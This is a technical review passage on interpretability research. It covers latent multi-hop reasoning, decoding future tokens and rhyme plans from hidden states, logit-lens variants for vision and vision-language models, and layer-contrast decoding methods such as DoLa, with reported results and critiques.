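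Models usually solve longer problems by writing out their steps, which reduces how much they must keep in their hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the ten strongest token directions at each position over a band of middle layers, except those for words the model was about to output. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, removing them hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

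A model's written reasoning may still leave out something that influenced its answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier to detect such omissions from Jacobian-lens readings taken throughout the reasoning. Averaged over five datasets, its balanced accuracy (0.5 is guessing) was 0.749 for a Qwen3 model and 0.737 for a Llama 3.1 model, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best alternative methods. The classifier still misjudges about a quarter of the explanations.

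### When a right answer counts as reasoning

Each hop of a two-hop question is an act of recall, and the process as a whole is reasoning if the second lookup uses the result of the first. The best test is therefore to change that result inside the model. If replacing *spider* with *ant* changes the answer to 6, and the swap takes effect before the answer appears, the model has reasoned on that prompt. If the model gives the same answer when the question leaves out the song or the relation, we should count the answer as recall or a guess.

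These conclusions apply to individual questions. A model may work through the bridge entity for an obscure song but remember the answer for a famous one, and it may use both routes at once. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* looks for the two-step route even where another route has more influence on the answer, so its evidence can't show which route determined the answer.

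A drop in accuracy after removing the strongest token directions doesn't show that a task requires reasoning, because the removal can also impair recall. In Sonnet 4.5, the heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on the 50 two-hop prompts to near zero and left MMLU scores almost unchanged. But it also reduced performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that rely largely on recall, to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

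## Do hidden states reveal words further ahead than the next one?

After reading "Madison Square Garden is located in", a language model should predict "New". It has little reason to predict this unless it already represents the answer as New York, so its hidden state at "in" may also encode "York", one step before the model has to write it. Unlike the bridge entities of two-hop questions, such words later appear in the text, so researchers can check a readout against what the model writes.

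Training also gives a model a direct reason to store information for later. The training loss adds up the losses at all positions in a text, and attention lets later positions read earlier states. Let ℓ_j be the loss at position j, and θ_i the weights as the model applies them at position i. The weights are the same at every position, so the gradient that updates them is the sum

Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

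The terms with j = i improve the prediction of the next token, while those with j > i change what the model computes at position i so that later predictions improve. The Jacobian lens also counts effects on later positions, but its ranked list doesn't show whether a word is due next or several words later.

### Future Lens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, measured how much a single hidden state of the 28-layer GPT-J contains about later tokens. They decoded the state in three ways:

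- They trained a linear map for each layer that takes the state at one token and predicts the last layer's state at a later token. GPT-J's own output step then turns the result into words. This is a tuned lens aimed at a later position.
- They copied the state into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", at the same layer, and let the model continue.
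- They replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors, which they trained for each layer so that the model, given the copied state, would reproduce its original predictions.

The table shows how often each method matched GPT-J's own top token over 1,000 test positions, using the best layer for each.

| Method | Next token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
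| Unrelated prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

For comparison, predictions based only on counts of which tokens follow each other in 900,000 documents got the second token right 20.1% of the time. The unrelated prompt was only slightly more accurate than this baseline, while the learned prompt more than doubled its accuracy. The learned prompt worked best on states from around layer 14, halfway through the network, whereas accuracy on the next token peaked at the last layer. This fits the pattern in Claude, where the final layers specialise in the word the model is about to output.

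The scores in the second row rise even though a state should contain less information about the fourth token than about the second, probably because the two prompt methods don't rely on the state alone. To decode "York", they also put "New" into the model's input, and to decode the fourth token they put in the three real tokens before it. The model can guess a good deal from those tokens. The linear map receives only the state, and its accuracy roughly halves between the second token and the fourth. Pal and colleagues have no simple baseline for the third and fourth tokens, so the evidence is solid for the second token and much weaker for the later ones.

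### How predictable text raises the scores

Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours passages that are easy to continue. The passages also came from GPT-J's training data, the Pile, so the model may have memorised some of them.

With the learned prompt, accuracy on the second token rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token. It was 26% where confidence was below 30%, 57% and 77% in the two ranges in between, and 95% where confidence was above 90%. The overall accuracy of 48% therefore depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard passages in the test set.

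The effect of the type of text is less clear. The learned prompt found the second token 52% of the time after an ordinary lower-case word, 33% after a number and 23% after a capitalised word fragment, but the last two groups contain only about 24 positions each. For names of several tokens in the test set, accuracy was slightly below the average for all text, at 44%, 42% and 37% for the second, third and fourth tokens. Pal and colleagues do give an example of a long name that the method finds. After "Marty McFly from", the state at layer 25 decodes to "Back to the Future".

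### Stored for later, or useful anyway?

Even a perfect decoder would not show why a hidden state contains information about later words. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something now that only helps later, possibly making its current prediction worse. Under breadcrumbs, the computation that best predicts the next token also happens to help with later ones. "New York" is a natural case of breadcrumbs, because a model needs the whole name to justify predicting "New".

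They tested this by removing the terms with j > i from the gradient. A model trained this way, which they call myopic, can still read earlier states, but those states are never trained to help later positions. If the myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary model must benefit from pre-caching.

One experiment trained models on a task that should require them to prepare information for later positions. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a coin flip. Depending on the flip, it has to output either x or the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. A two-layer model has little room to compute ten sines at once, so it does better if it computes each sine in advance, at the position where x appears, even though the sine isn't needed there. Ordinary training found this solution even when only 1% of positions required the sum, so that more than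 90% of the stored sines were never used. The ordinary model's normalised loss was 0.096. A myopic model, whose training gave earlier positions no incentive to help later ones, had a loss of 1.10, not far from the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the first layer's output. The probes couldn't have computed it from x, because sin(10x) has almost no linear relationship to x.

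On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. Wu, Morris and Levine trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on 4.6 million short passages.

| Model | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Model that reads the ordinary model's earlier states but only has to predict the next token | 3.26 |
| Model with no access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

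Access to earlier positions improves the ordinary model by 2.05 and the myopic one by 1.93, so about 94% of the benefit remains without any reward for preparing ahead. The third row shows that the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the next token for the sake of later ones, since a model that was free to ignore later tokens did only 0.02 better.

So most of what a small model's states reveal about later words is probably a side effect. The gap grew with size, though, among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters fine-tuned in both ways. Even the largest is small by current standards, and the passages were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation. An average over all tokens can also hide preparation that matters in only a few places, such as the end of a line of verse.

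### Rhymes chosen before the line

*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents a goal, such as a rhyme, before reaching it. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the goal. Only evidence of backward planning shows that the goal shapes the text, since a model could represent a likely rhyme without using it to write the line.

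The best-known evidence comes from Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 work at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jacopin (2026) describes in detail in *Planning or Improvisation?*. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it ended the next line with "rabbit". They read its internal state with a transcoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's computations as units that are easier to label. Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and activating a unit for "green" changed the final word, but only at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, activating a planned word there made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found such units in only about half of the poems, so either the transcoder missed some or the model doesn't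 always plan.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has an example of both stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the Jacobian lens already showed *fight*. Swapping the direction for *fight* with the one for *light* made the line end in "morning light" instead. The swap therefore also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", which fits only the new ending.

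This is good evidence that the intended ending affects earlier words, but it comes from one couplet. The swap also covered every position, including the one where the model predicted "morning", so it can't show that the model had selected the ending at the line break. The only evidence for that is the readout.

Results from open models are mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers suppressed the rhyme units at the end of a couplet's first line and steered the model towards another rhyme. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the second line then ended on the new rhyme. To test whether the line's earlier words had been chosen to lead to that rhyme, they removed the last word and asked the model to complete the line. With steering on, the model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the steered ones. With steering off, it still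 returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time after the steered words. These models seem to pick an ending early without writing towards it, unlike Claude in the *light* example.

Model size may be the reason, but researchers disagree about how large a model must be before it plans. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme from states at the line break and at each word after it. Only the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested had a clear advantage at the line break, and models of up to 8 billion parameters had none. However, *What's the plan?* reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, some as small as 1 billion parameters. The two papers use different measures, and a probe can miss a plan that steering would reveal.

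Jacopin looked for the Claude result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. Steering changed the rhyme only when applied at the last token of the prompt, right before the model had to produce the rhyming word. When Jacopin steered at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the injected word was the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme six words later stayed the same.

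Jacopin chose units by the words they promote, which could miss a plan stored in another form. A second test avoids this by replacing the entire hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a nearly identical poem that rhymes differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Claude result generalises rather than a refutation of it, which seems right given how small the models are.

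Rhyme dominates this research partly because it is easy to detect. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that rhyming verse is common enough in training data for transcoders to develop separate units for rhyme groups. The researchers found no comparable groups of units for types of code or for cooking, so their method couldn't locate planning there. Small models may still plan in such texts, but the results on poems don't show that they do.

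### Properties of a whole answer

Exact words quickly become harder to decode further ahead, but broader properties of an answer may be readable much earlier. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural probes on models' hidden states after the prompt but before the first word of the answer. The probes predicted six properties of the answer: its length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining itself, whether the answer would be correct, and whether the model would correctly agree or disagree with a factual claim.

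Dong and colleagues tested four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base models behind them. The probes for length and reasoning steps correlated strongly with the real values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. The other four probes did better than chance in both kinds of model. Most of these results held, with lower accuracy, when they trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Length and reasoning steps were easiest to read in the middle layers, and the choice of animal or option in the later ones.

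Some of this success may reflect the prompt more than any planning by the model. A hard maths problem needs more steps than an easy one, so a probe that detects difficulty will predict the number of steps even if the model has planned none of them. A probe that sees only the wording of the prompt would therefore be a better baseline than chance. The models also always chose their most probable next token, so the prompt fixed the entire answer, and the question is how easily a probe can extract it. The story animal is more convincing evidence of planning, since the prompt asks for an animal without naming the one that the model will pick.

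When Dong and colleagues applied the probes during generation, accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the answer and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an outline, then local word choice, then refinement. But they trained the probes on states at the end of the prompt, so the dip may only mean the model stores the same information differently once it starts writing.

The models could not report these properties well themselves. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, base models gave estimates that barely correlated with the real length, and most chat models did only slightly better.

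### The other speaker's next word

Full-duplex speech models listen and speak at the same time, so they process both the user's audio and their own. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to one of them, PersonaPlex, while a user asked it to compare renewable energy sources and "explain their pros and cons". While the model was silent, its middle layers decoded to guesses about what the user would say next.

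| Word just heard | Middle-layer readout | User's next word |
|---|---|---|
| explain | why, how, personal | their |
| their | own, pro | pros |
| pros | and | and |
| and | con, cons | cons |

These readouts reach only one word ahead, and "pros and cons" is a stock phrase, so the example shows little about how well the model anticipates less predictable speech. The new finding is that the model anticipates another speaker's words. The final layers showed no such guesses because they produce the model's own output, which is mostly silence while the user talks.

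Across 100 recorded exchanges, the middle layers gave high probability to the user's next piece of sound while the user was speaking, and that probability fell quickly afterwards. When a user interrupted the model in mid-sentence, these predictions took about 0.6 seconds to return, and the model often missed the first word of the interruption. Chang and colleagues then added a vector that moved the hidden states from the speaking pattern towards the listening one. PersonaPlex's accuracy on questions whose key word came first rose from 28% to 45%.

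## Does layer-by-layer decoding work on images?

PersonaPlex takes audio as input, yet the logit lens decoded its middle layers into words. Images are harder to decode this way because the lens is built on next-word prediction, and an image patch has no next word.

A vision transformer cuts a picture into a grid of equal squares called patches. A learned matrix turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the network adds another vector that marks the patch's position. The layers work much as in a language model, except that every patch can attend to every other. In the usual design for classifying pictures, the sequence also includes a class token, a vector that starts out the same for every picture. After the last layer, the model multiplies the class token's state by a matrix with one row per category to get a score for each category, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

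A vision-language model outputs text. A small network, the projector, converts the vision model's vector for each image patch to the length that the language model uses. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens, although they aren't entries in the vocabulary, and the language model processes them along with the text. For *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built nine such models by training only the projector. Most of the nine still produced reasonable captions.

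### Reading categories from patches

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, adapted the logit lens to vision transformers. They multiply any patch's state, at any layer, by the class matrix W_C:

scores = W_C h_l

An image transformer normally applies its classifier only to the class token after the last layer. Layer-by-layer decoding also applies it to image patches and earlier layers, and ranks categories, such as animals, instead of words. Vilas and colleagues tested seven models on images labeled to show which pixels belong to the object. In all seven, the correct category rose in the ranking from layer to layer. After the last layer, it ranked first for 60.73% of patches in the simplest model and for 52% to 90% in the others. The model that reached 90% distinguishes only 100 categories.

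This result depends on patches attending to each other. When the researchers blocked that attention, the 60.73% fell to 0.12%. The right category emerged in earlier layers for patches that show the object than for background patches, but the gap mostly closed in the deeper layers. Even when the researchers removed all the object patches before the first layer, the right category still ranked first for 38.68% of the background patches, down from 56.24%. So a patch of grass may decode to *zebra* only because its surroundings suggest a zebra.

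In six of the seven models, the answer comes from the class token alone, so the patches' states after the last layer can't affect it. The 60.73% was therefore measured on states that the model discards, like those of the last-layer patches in the vision transformers that count objects.

To find out which patches matter, Vilas and colleagues applied W_C to the class token at each layer and calculated how much extra attention to each patch would favour the right category. They then removed patches, starting with the least important by this measure, and the simplest model kept or improved its accuracy after losing up to 60% of them. Linear probes often decoded the category from the inner layers more accurately than W_C did, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches the model needed. This supports W_C as a guide to what the model uses, though the test relies on readouts from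 the class token, not from the patches.

Decoding with W_C can only produce categories that the model was trained on. CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, has no fixed list of categories. Krojer and colleagues report that Gandelsman and colleagues instead used a pool of text descriptions to interpret what CLIP's components contribute.

### Removing the patches that show an object

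A lens on visual tokens is useful only if those tokens hold the information the model needs to recognise an object. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested this on LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The researchers replaced the visual tokens covering an object with the average visual token from 50,000 images, which removes the content but keeps a typical vector length. Because a model can sometimes guess an object from its surroundings, they looked for cases where it relied on the object's own patches. Their baselines replaced other tokens, including those that a gradient-based method rated most important for the answer. Replacing the object's tokens made LLaVA significantly worse at identifying it.

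*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test on three models. Replacing the object's tokens harmed performance more than replacing the same number of tokens chosen at random or by gradients, and it reduced the models' ability to locate an object more than their ability to name it. Both experiments show that the models use the information in these tokens, but not that a lens decodes it correctly.

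### Finding and erasing objects that aren't there

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that a picture doesn't contain, an error known as hallucination. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the logit lens to detect these objects in LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, each with 7 billion parameters. Their measure, internal confidence, is the highest probability that the lens gives to the object's word at any visual token and any layer:

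c_o = max over l and i of p_(l,i)(o)

Here o is the object, l the layer and i the visual token. On 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object, internal confidence was generally higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones. Jiang and colleagues used internal confidence to pick out hallucinated objects. This improved mean average precision, which scores how well a ranking separates two groups, by 22.45% in one model and 47.17% in the other. In LLaVA, the visual tokens with the highest probability for an object tended to be the ones that show it.

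To remove an object from a caption, they edited the visual tokens. The direction t is the language model's hidden state at the last token of the object's name. Each visual token's state k becomes

k′ = k − α (k · t / |t|²) t

if k · t is positive, and otherwise stays the same. For example, if k is (3, 1) and t is (0, 2), then α = 1 gives (3, 0), which erases the object's direction exactly. The researchers set α to 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA. In the example, 3.5 gives (3, −2.5), so the edit does more than erase and pushes the state away from the object.

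| Share of objects that disappeared from the caption | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects, edited one at a time | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Hallucinated objects, edited all at once | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Real objects, edited one at a time | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| Real objects, edited all at once | 15.0% | 8.3% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that hallucinated objects leave weaker traces in the visual tokens. That fits the model's lower internal confidence in those objects, but the researchers also chose α and the layers to remove as many hallucinated objects as possible, which may explain part of the gap.

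For this table, human labels identified the hallucinated objects. Erasing all of them at once cut their share of the objects mentioned from 15.0% to 8.9% in InstructBLIP and from 14.6% to 11.2% in LLaVA. When internal confidence was used to identify them instead, hallucinations fell by up to 25.7%. The captions changed, so the models use something along t. But t comes from a hidden state for text, not from W_U, so the edit doesn't test whether the models use what the logit lens reads.

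### Why W_U reads visual tokens poorly

Training does little to fit W_U to visual tokens, because it measures a vision-language model's errors only at positions where the model has to produce text. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) point out in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* that the training gradient for a visual token's state after the last layer is therefore exactly zero. Training shapes visual tokens' earlier states only through attention from text positions, which is often weak.

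Visual tokens also change little as they pass through the network. Krojer and colleagues compared each token's state at each layer with its input vector. The cosine similarity often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for text tokens, but often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers for visual tokens. Visual tokens therefore don't move towards the output's directions as text tokens do.

Even when the logit lens produces a sensible word, that word may not describe the image patch. On a patch showing the printed word "couch", it gave *potato*, a plausible next word.

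The tuned lens can't solve this, because it learns to match the model's final prediction at each position, and the model isn't trained to make meaningful predictions at visual tokens. Krojer and colleagues trained translators on about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 pictures. The table shows the share of visual tokens with a readable description, averaged over layers, for four of the nine models they built. Each column names the language model and the image encoder.

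| Lens | OLMo 7B with CLIP | Qwen2 7B with SigLIP | Llama 3 8B with DINOv2 | Llama 3 8B with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 34.3% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Tuned lens | 25.2% | 7.4% | 6.4% | 8.9% |
| LatentLens | 72.3% | 74.3% | 77.4% | 62.3% |

### Comparing patches with words in context

LatentLens, the method in the last row, reads a visual token by finding the stored hidden states with the highest cosine similarity to it, without using W_U. Krojer and colleagues collected these states by running about 3 million short picture descriptions through the language model and saving hidden states for their words at eight layers. A match can come from any of those layers. One patch of a building matched *clocks* in "stone tower with gold clocks". Unlike the template lens, which averages many states for each word, LatentLens keeps them separate and can return the whole description.

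GPT-5 scored each readout using the picture, with the patch marked, and the five closest words. It counted the visual token as readable if at least one word named something in that region, a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. Across 15 models, including six existing ones, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens readable. The figure was 24% for the logit lens and 32% for comparing each token with the model's table of input embeddings.

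The 68% should be discounted somewhat because the criterion is generous. In one test, Krojer and colleagues trained a projector only to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of a picture. About 38% of its visual tokens still counted as readable, but their descriptions used the same few generic words, such as "upper" and "background". However, a projector that had barely begun training scored only about 12%, so the descriptions don't fit just any vector. LatentLens also did worse on two larger existing models, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, reading only 33% to 35% of their visual tokens.

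Visual tokens entering the language model from the projector tended to be closest to stored text states from the middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16, rather than to input embeddings. Patches thus seem to enter the model resembling words it has already interpreted in context. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether these readouts affect the model's behaviour, so the similarity does not show that the model uses them.

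### Borrowing the heads that read text

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, built a lens from parts of the model that already turn pictures into words. They printed random English words on photographs and asked four vision-language models to transcribe them. They scored each attention head by applying the logit lens to its output just before the answer. Most high-scoring heads were in late layers. Replacing the outputs of the top 10% with their averages destroyed the models' ability to transcribe, while doing the same to the same number of randomly chosen late heads did less damage.

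These heads turned out to do more than read text. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers". The researchers therefore added up the matrices that determine what each head copies:

L = Σ W_O W_V

where W_V converts the state that a head attends to and W_O converts the result into what the head adds to the residual stream. Their verbalization lens is

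p_l = softmax(W_U norm(L h_l))

with the same L at every layer. The matrix does for a visual token what the heads would do if they all attended to it.

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the new lens could tell pictures containing a given COCO object from pictures without it. It separated them almost perfectly from the first layer onwards, while the logit lens did well only in later layers. A version of the new lens built from all heads worked less well. They cite the earlier LLaVA study, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, among work that places the match between pictures and words only in the middle layers. The new lens's results suggest that the match exists at the input and that W_U alone does not reveal it.

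The new lens was only slightly better at locating objects. The researchers marked the patches where the object's word scored above a threshold, then divided their overlap with the patches the object actually occupied by the total area covered by the two sets. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the new lens scored 0.190, compared with 0.161 for the logit lens and 0.167 for the same number of random heads. A GPT-5 judge found the new lens about as readable as LatentLens on three models and 40.5 percentage points better on LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

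Of the three methods from 2026, this one has the best evidence that the model uses the information the lens decodes. Feucht and colleagues converted u_c, W_U's row for a concept, into a direction for visual tokens, v_c = L⁺u_c, where L⁺ is a pseudoinverse that keeps only L's strongest directions. At every layer, they removed the direction for the object in the picture and added the direction for a randomly chosen object. Qwen3-VL-2B then described a red-brown ant as an iPod of the same colour "resting on a green plant stem". On 256 pictures, these directions changed captions more effectively than W_U's own rows did. They usually had to add the new direction more strongly than they removed the old one, by a factor of 4 or 5 in the published examples, so the directions probably capture only part of what the model represents about an object.

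### Training patches to keep their words

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki change the model instead of the lens. They fine-tune it with an additional loss that makes patches showing a cat predict *cat* and other patches not predict it. If v is the word and p_s(v) its probability under the logit lens at visual token s after the last layer, the loss is

average of −ln p_s(v) inside the object's box + average of −ln(1 − p_s(v)) outside it

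If the lens gives *cat* a probability of 0.1 everywhere, each patch inside the box contributes 2.30 to the loss and each patch outside contributes 0.11, so training mostly raises the word's probability where the cat is. The table compares this training with ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the additional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the logit lens's map and the described object (RefCOCO) | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
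| Yes/no questions about whether an object is present (POPE) | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| The same questions, after fine-tuning only on RefCOCO data | 86.8% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| Median error when pointing at an object's centre, in pixels | 7.07 | 6.95 | 6.30 |
| General questions about pictures (VQAv2) | 80.5 | 80.6 | 80.9 |

The first row is weak evidence that the model has improved, because that test measures the same maps that the loss trains. The other rows measure the model's answers, and the gains there are smaller. Some of those gains may come from the information in the boxes, since ordinary fine-tuning on yes/no questions doesn't tell the model where an object is.

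The loss also applies only after the last layer, where no later computation uses the visual tokens, so any benefit to the answers must come from how it changes earlier layers. A sharp map of the cat after the last layer shows that the model can locate the cat, but the model can't be using that map to answer.

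## Can middle-layer predictions make text generation more accurate or faster?

A language model normally chooses each token from its last hidden state alone, but some methods also apply the logit lens to earlier layers during generation. Some of these compare an early prediction with the final one to try to make the answer more accurate. Others use the early layers to guess tokens with less computation, so that the model finishes sooner. The speed gains have proved more reliable than the accuracy gains.

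### Subtracting an early prediction

A model asked for the capital of Washington State may answer Seattle, the state's best-known city, instead of Olympia. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) suggests that *Seattle* has a high probability at every layer because it is a plausible kind of word for that place in the sentence, while the probability of *Olympia* grows only as higher layers add factual knowledge. If so, the growth in a token's probability is a better guide to the truth than its final probability.

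Their method, Decoding by Contrasting Layers, has four steps for each new token:

1. Apply the logit lens to a range of candidate early layers.
2. Pick the layer whose distribution, p_M, differs most from the final distribution, p. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from the midpoint between them.
3. Drop every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
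4. Give each remaining token v the score ln p(v) − ln p_M(v), and apply softmax to the scores.

The table works through the Washington question with invented probabilities.

| Token | Last layer | Early layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seattle* | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| *Olympia* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| *Spokane* | 0.001 | 0.00001 | Dropped (4.61 otherwise) |

Ordinary decoding picks *Seattle*, while DoLa picks *Olympia*, with a probability of 0.78 if step 3 leaves only these two tokens. Without the cut-off, which is 0.045 here, DoLa would pick *Spokane* because its tiny probability grew a hundredfold.

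The same subtraction can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Massachusetts, Boston, which is also the state's best-known city. If the last layer gives *Boston* 0.60 and *Springfield* 0.10, and the early layer gives them 0.50 and 0.02, their scores are 0.18 and 1.61. *Springfield* is above the cut-off of 0.06, so DoLa picks it. DoLa favors tokens whose probability grows most proportionally, whether or not they are true, so it helps only if true answers tend to grow more than false ones.

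Chuang and colleagues choose an early layer separately for each token because predictions settle at different depths for different words. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, they found which layer's prediction differed most from the last layer's. For 76% of ordinary tokens, it was the embedding. For tokens in names, it was the embedding only 36% of the time and one of the upper layers more than half of the time. They interpret this to mean that later layers are still changing the prediction of a name after they have stopped changing that of a word like "the".

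### The gains on the first LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, DoLa raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 percentage points. Plain LLaMA-33B gave 4 July 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, and with DoLa it gave the correct date, 2 August. DoLa could also make answers worse. Asked about the effects of red shoes, the plain model declined to comment, while the model with DoLa answered that they make it harder to hide.

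The gains on other tests were smaller. On FACTOR, which asks a model to pick the true continuation of a passage, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points. On the maths problems of GSM8K, accuracy fell by 0.3 points in the smallest model and rose by 1.3 to 2.8 points in the others. DoLa made generation only 1% to 8% slower.

An extra experiment in the paper casts doubt on the explanation. The researchers always subtracted the prediction read from the embedding, before any layer had run. This raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 25.6% to 31.6% on MC1, the version of TruthfulQA in which the model has to rank the one true answer first. Full DoLa reached 32.2%. An embedding depends only on the last token read, so it can't contain a half-formed answer to the question. Most of the improvement on this test must therefore come from something other than subtracting a half-formed answer.

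Part of another DoLa score on TruthfulQA came from how the researchers calculated it. The multiple-choice test adds up a score for each token in an answer. Log-probabilities are never positive, so an extra token can't raise an answer's total. DoLa's raw scores can be positive, so a long answer may score higher just because it is long. Applying softmax, as in step 4, removes this problem, but Chuang and colleagues left it out for these questions because, as they say in an appendix, the results were better without it. When Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) put it back in *Steering off Course*, LLaMA-7B's score on MC2, which measures the share of probability on true answers, fell from 64% to 52%. Ordinary decoding scored 41%.

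### Where the gain disappears

Da Silva and colleagues also ran DoLa on ten models, trying four ranges of candidate layers and several cut-offs. They report results from the best setting for each model, which favours DoLa. The table gives these results in percent, with ordinary decoding before the arrow and DoLa after it.

| Model | TruthfulQA, MC1 | TruthfulQA, MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
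| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

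Only Llama 1 and Pythia gained much, and Pythia got worse on FACTOR. Chuang and colleagues had already seen DoLa fail on GPT-2 Medium, where it cut accuracy on the news part of FACTOR from 41.0% to 22.2%. They guessed that such a small model doesn't store enough distinct knowledge in its layers. Small size can't explain the new failures, since three of the models have 70 billion parameters or more.

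Da Silva and colleagues blame the assumption that facts emerge gradually. They used the logit lens to follow the right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions through the layers, and both started with low probabilities that rose sharply at the same layer. Probabilities from a layer before the jump therefore don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Several rows of the table show no change, and *PruneCD* (2025) suggests why. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa often selects the earliest layer it can. The early readouts had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final output. The maximum for the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76 nats, so if the reported figure is in nats, the early readouts were almost uniform. Subtracting a uniform distribution changes every token's score by the same amount, so softmax would return the original probabilities and *Seattle*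 would stay ahead. This is likely to happen because DoLa selects the layer that differs most from the last, which is often the one from which the lens can read least.

*PruneCD* instead gets its weaker prediction by removing a few layers, such as 6, 7, 9 and 12, and running the rest of the model. It also notes that in multilingual tasks, the early and final layers may favour different languages. If the early layer favours *flower* and the last one favours 花, comparing them does little to show whether 花 is correct.

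### Following the change across all layers

Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, use every early layer instead of selecting one. They look at how the logits changed between an early layer and the last, and ask which token that change was favouring. For each of the model's leading tokens, they compare the change with the direction that would raise this token's probability fastest, starting from the early layer. The closer the match, the more weight the token gets. Averaged over the layers, the weights form a distribution m, and the method moves the final logits towards it:

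new logit(v) = logit(v) − α (p(v) − m(v))

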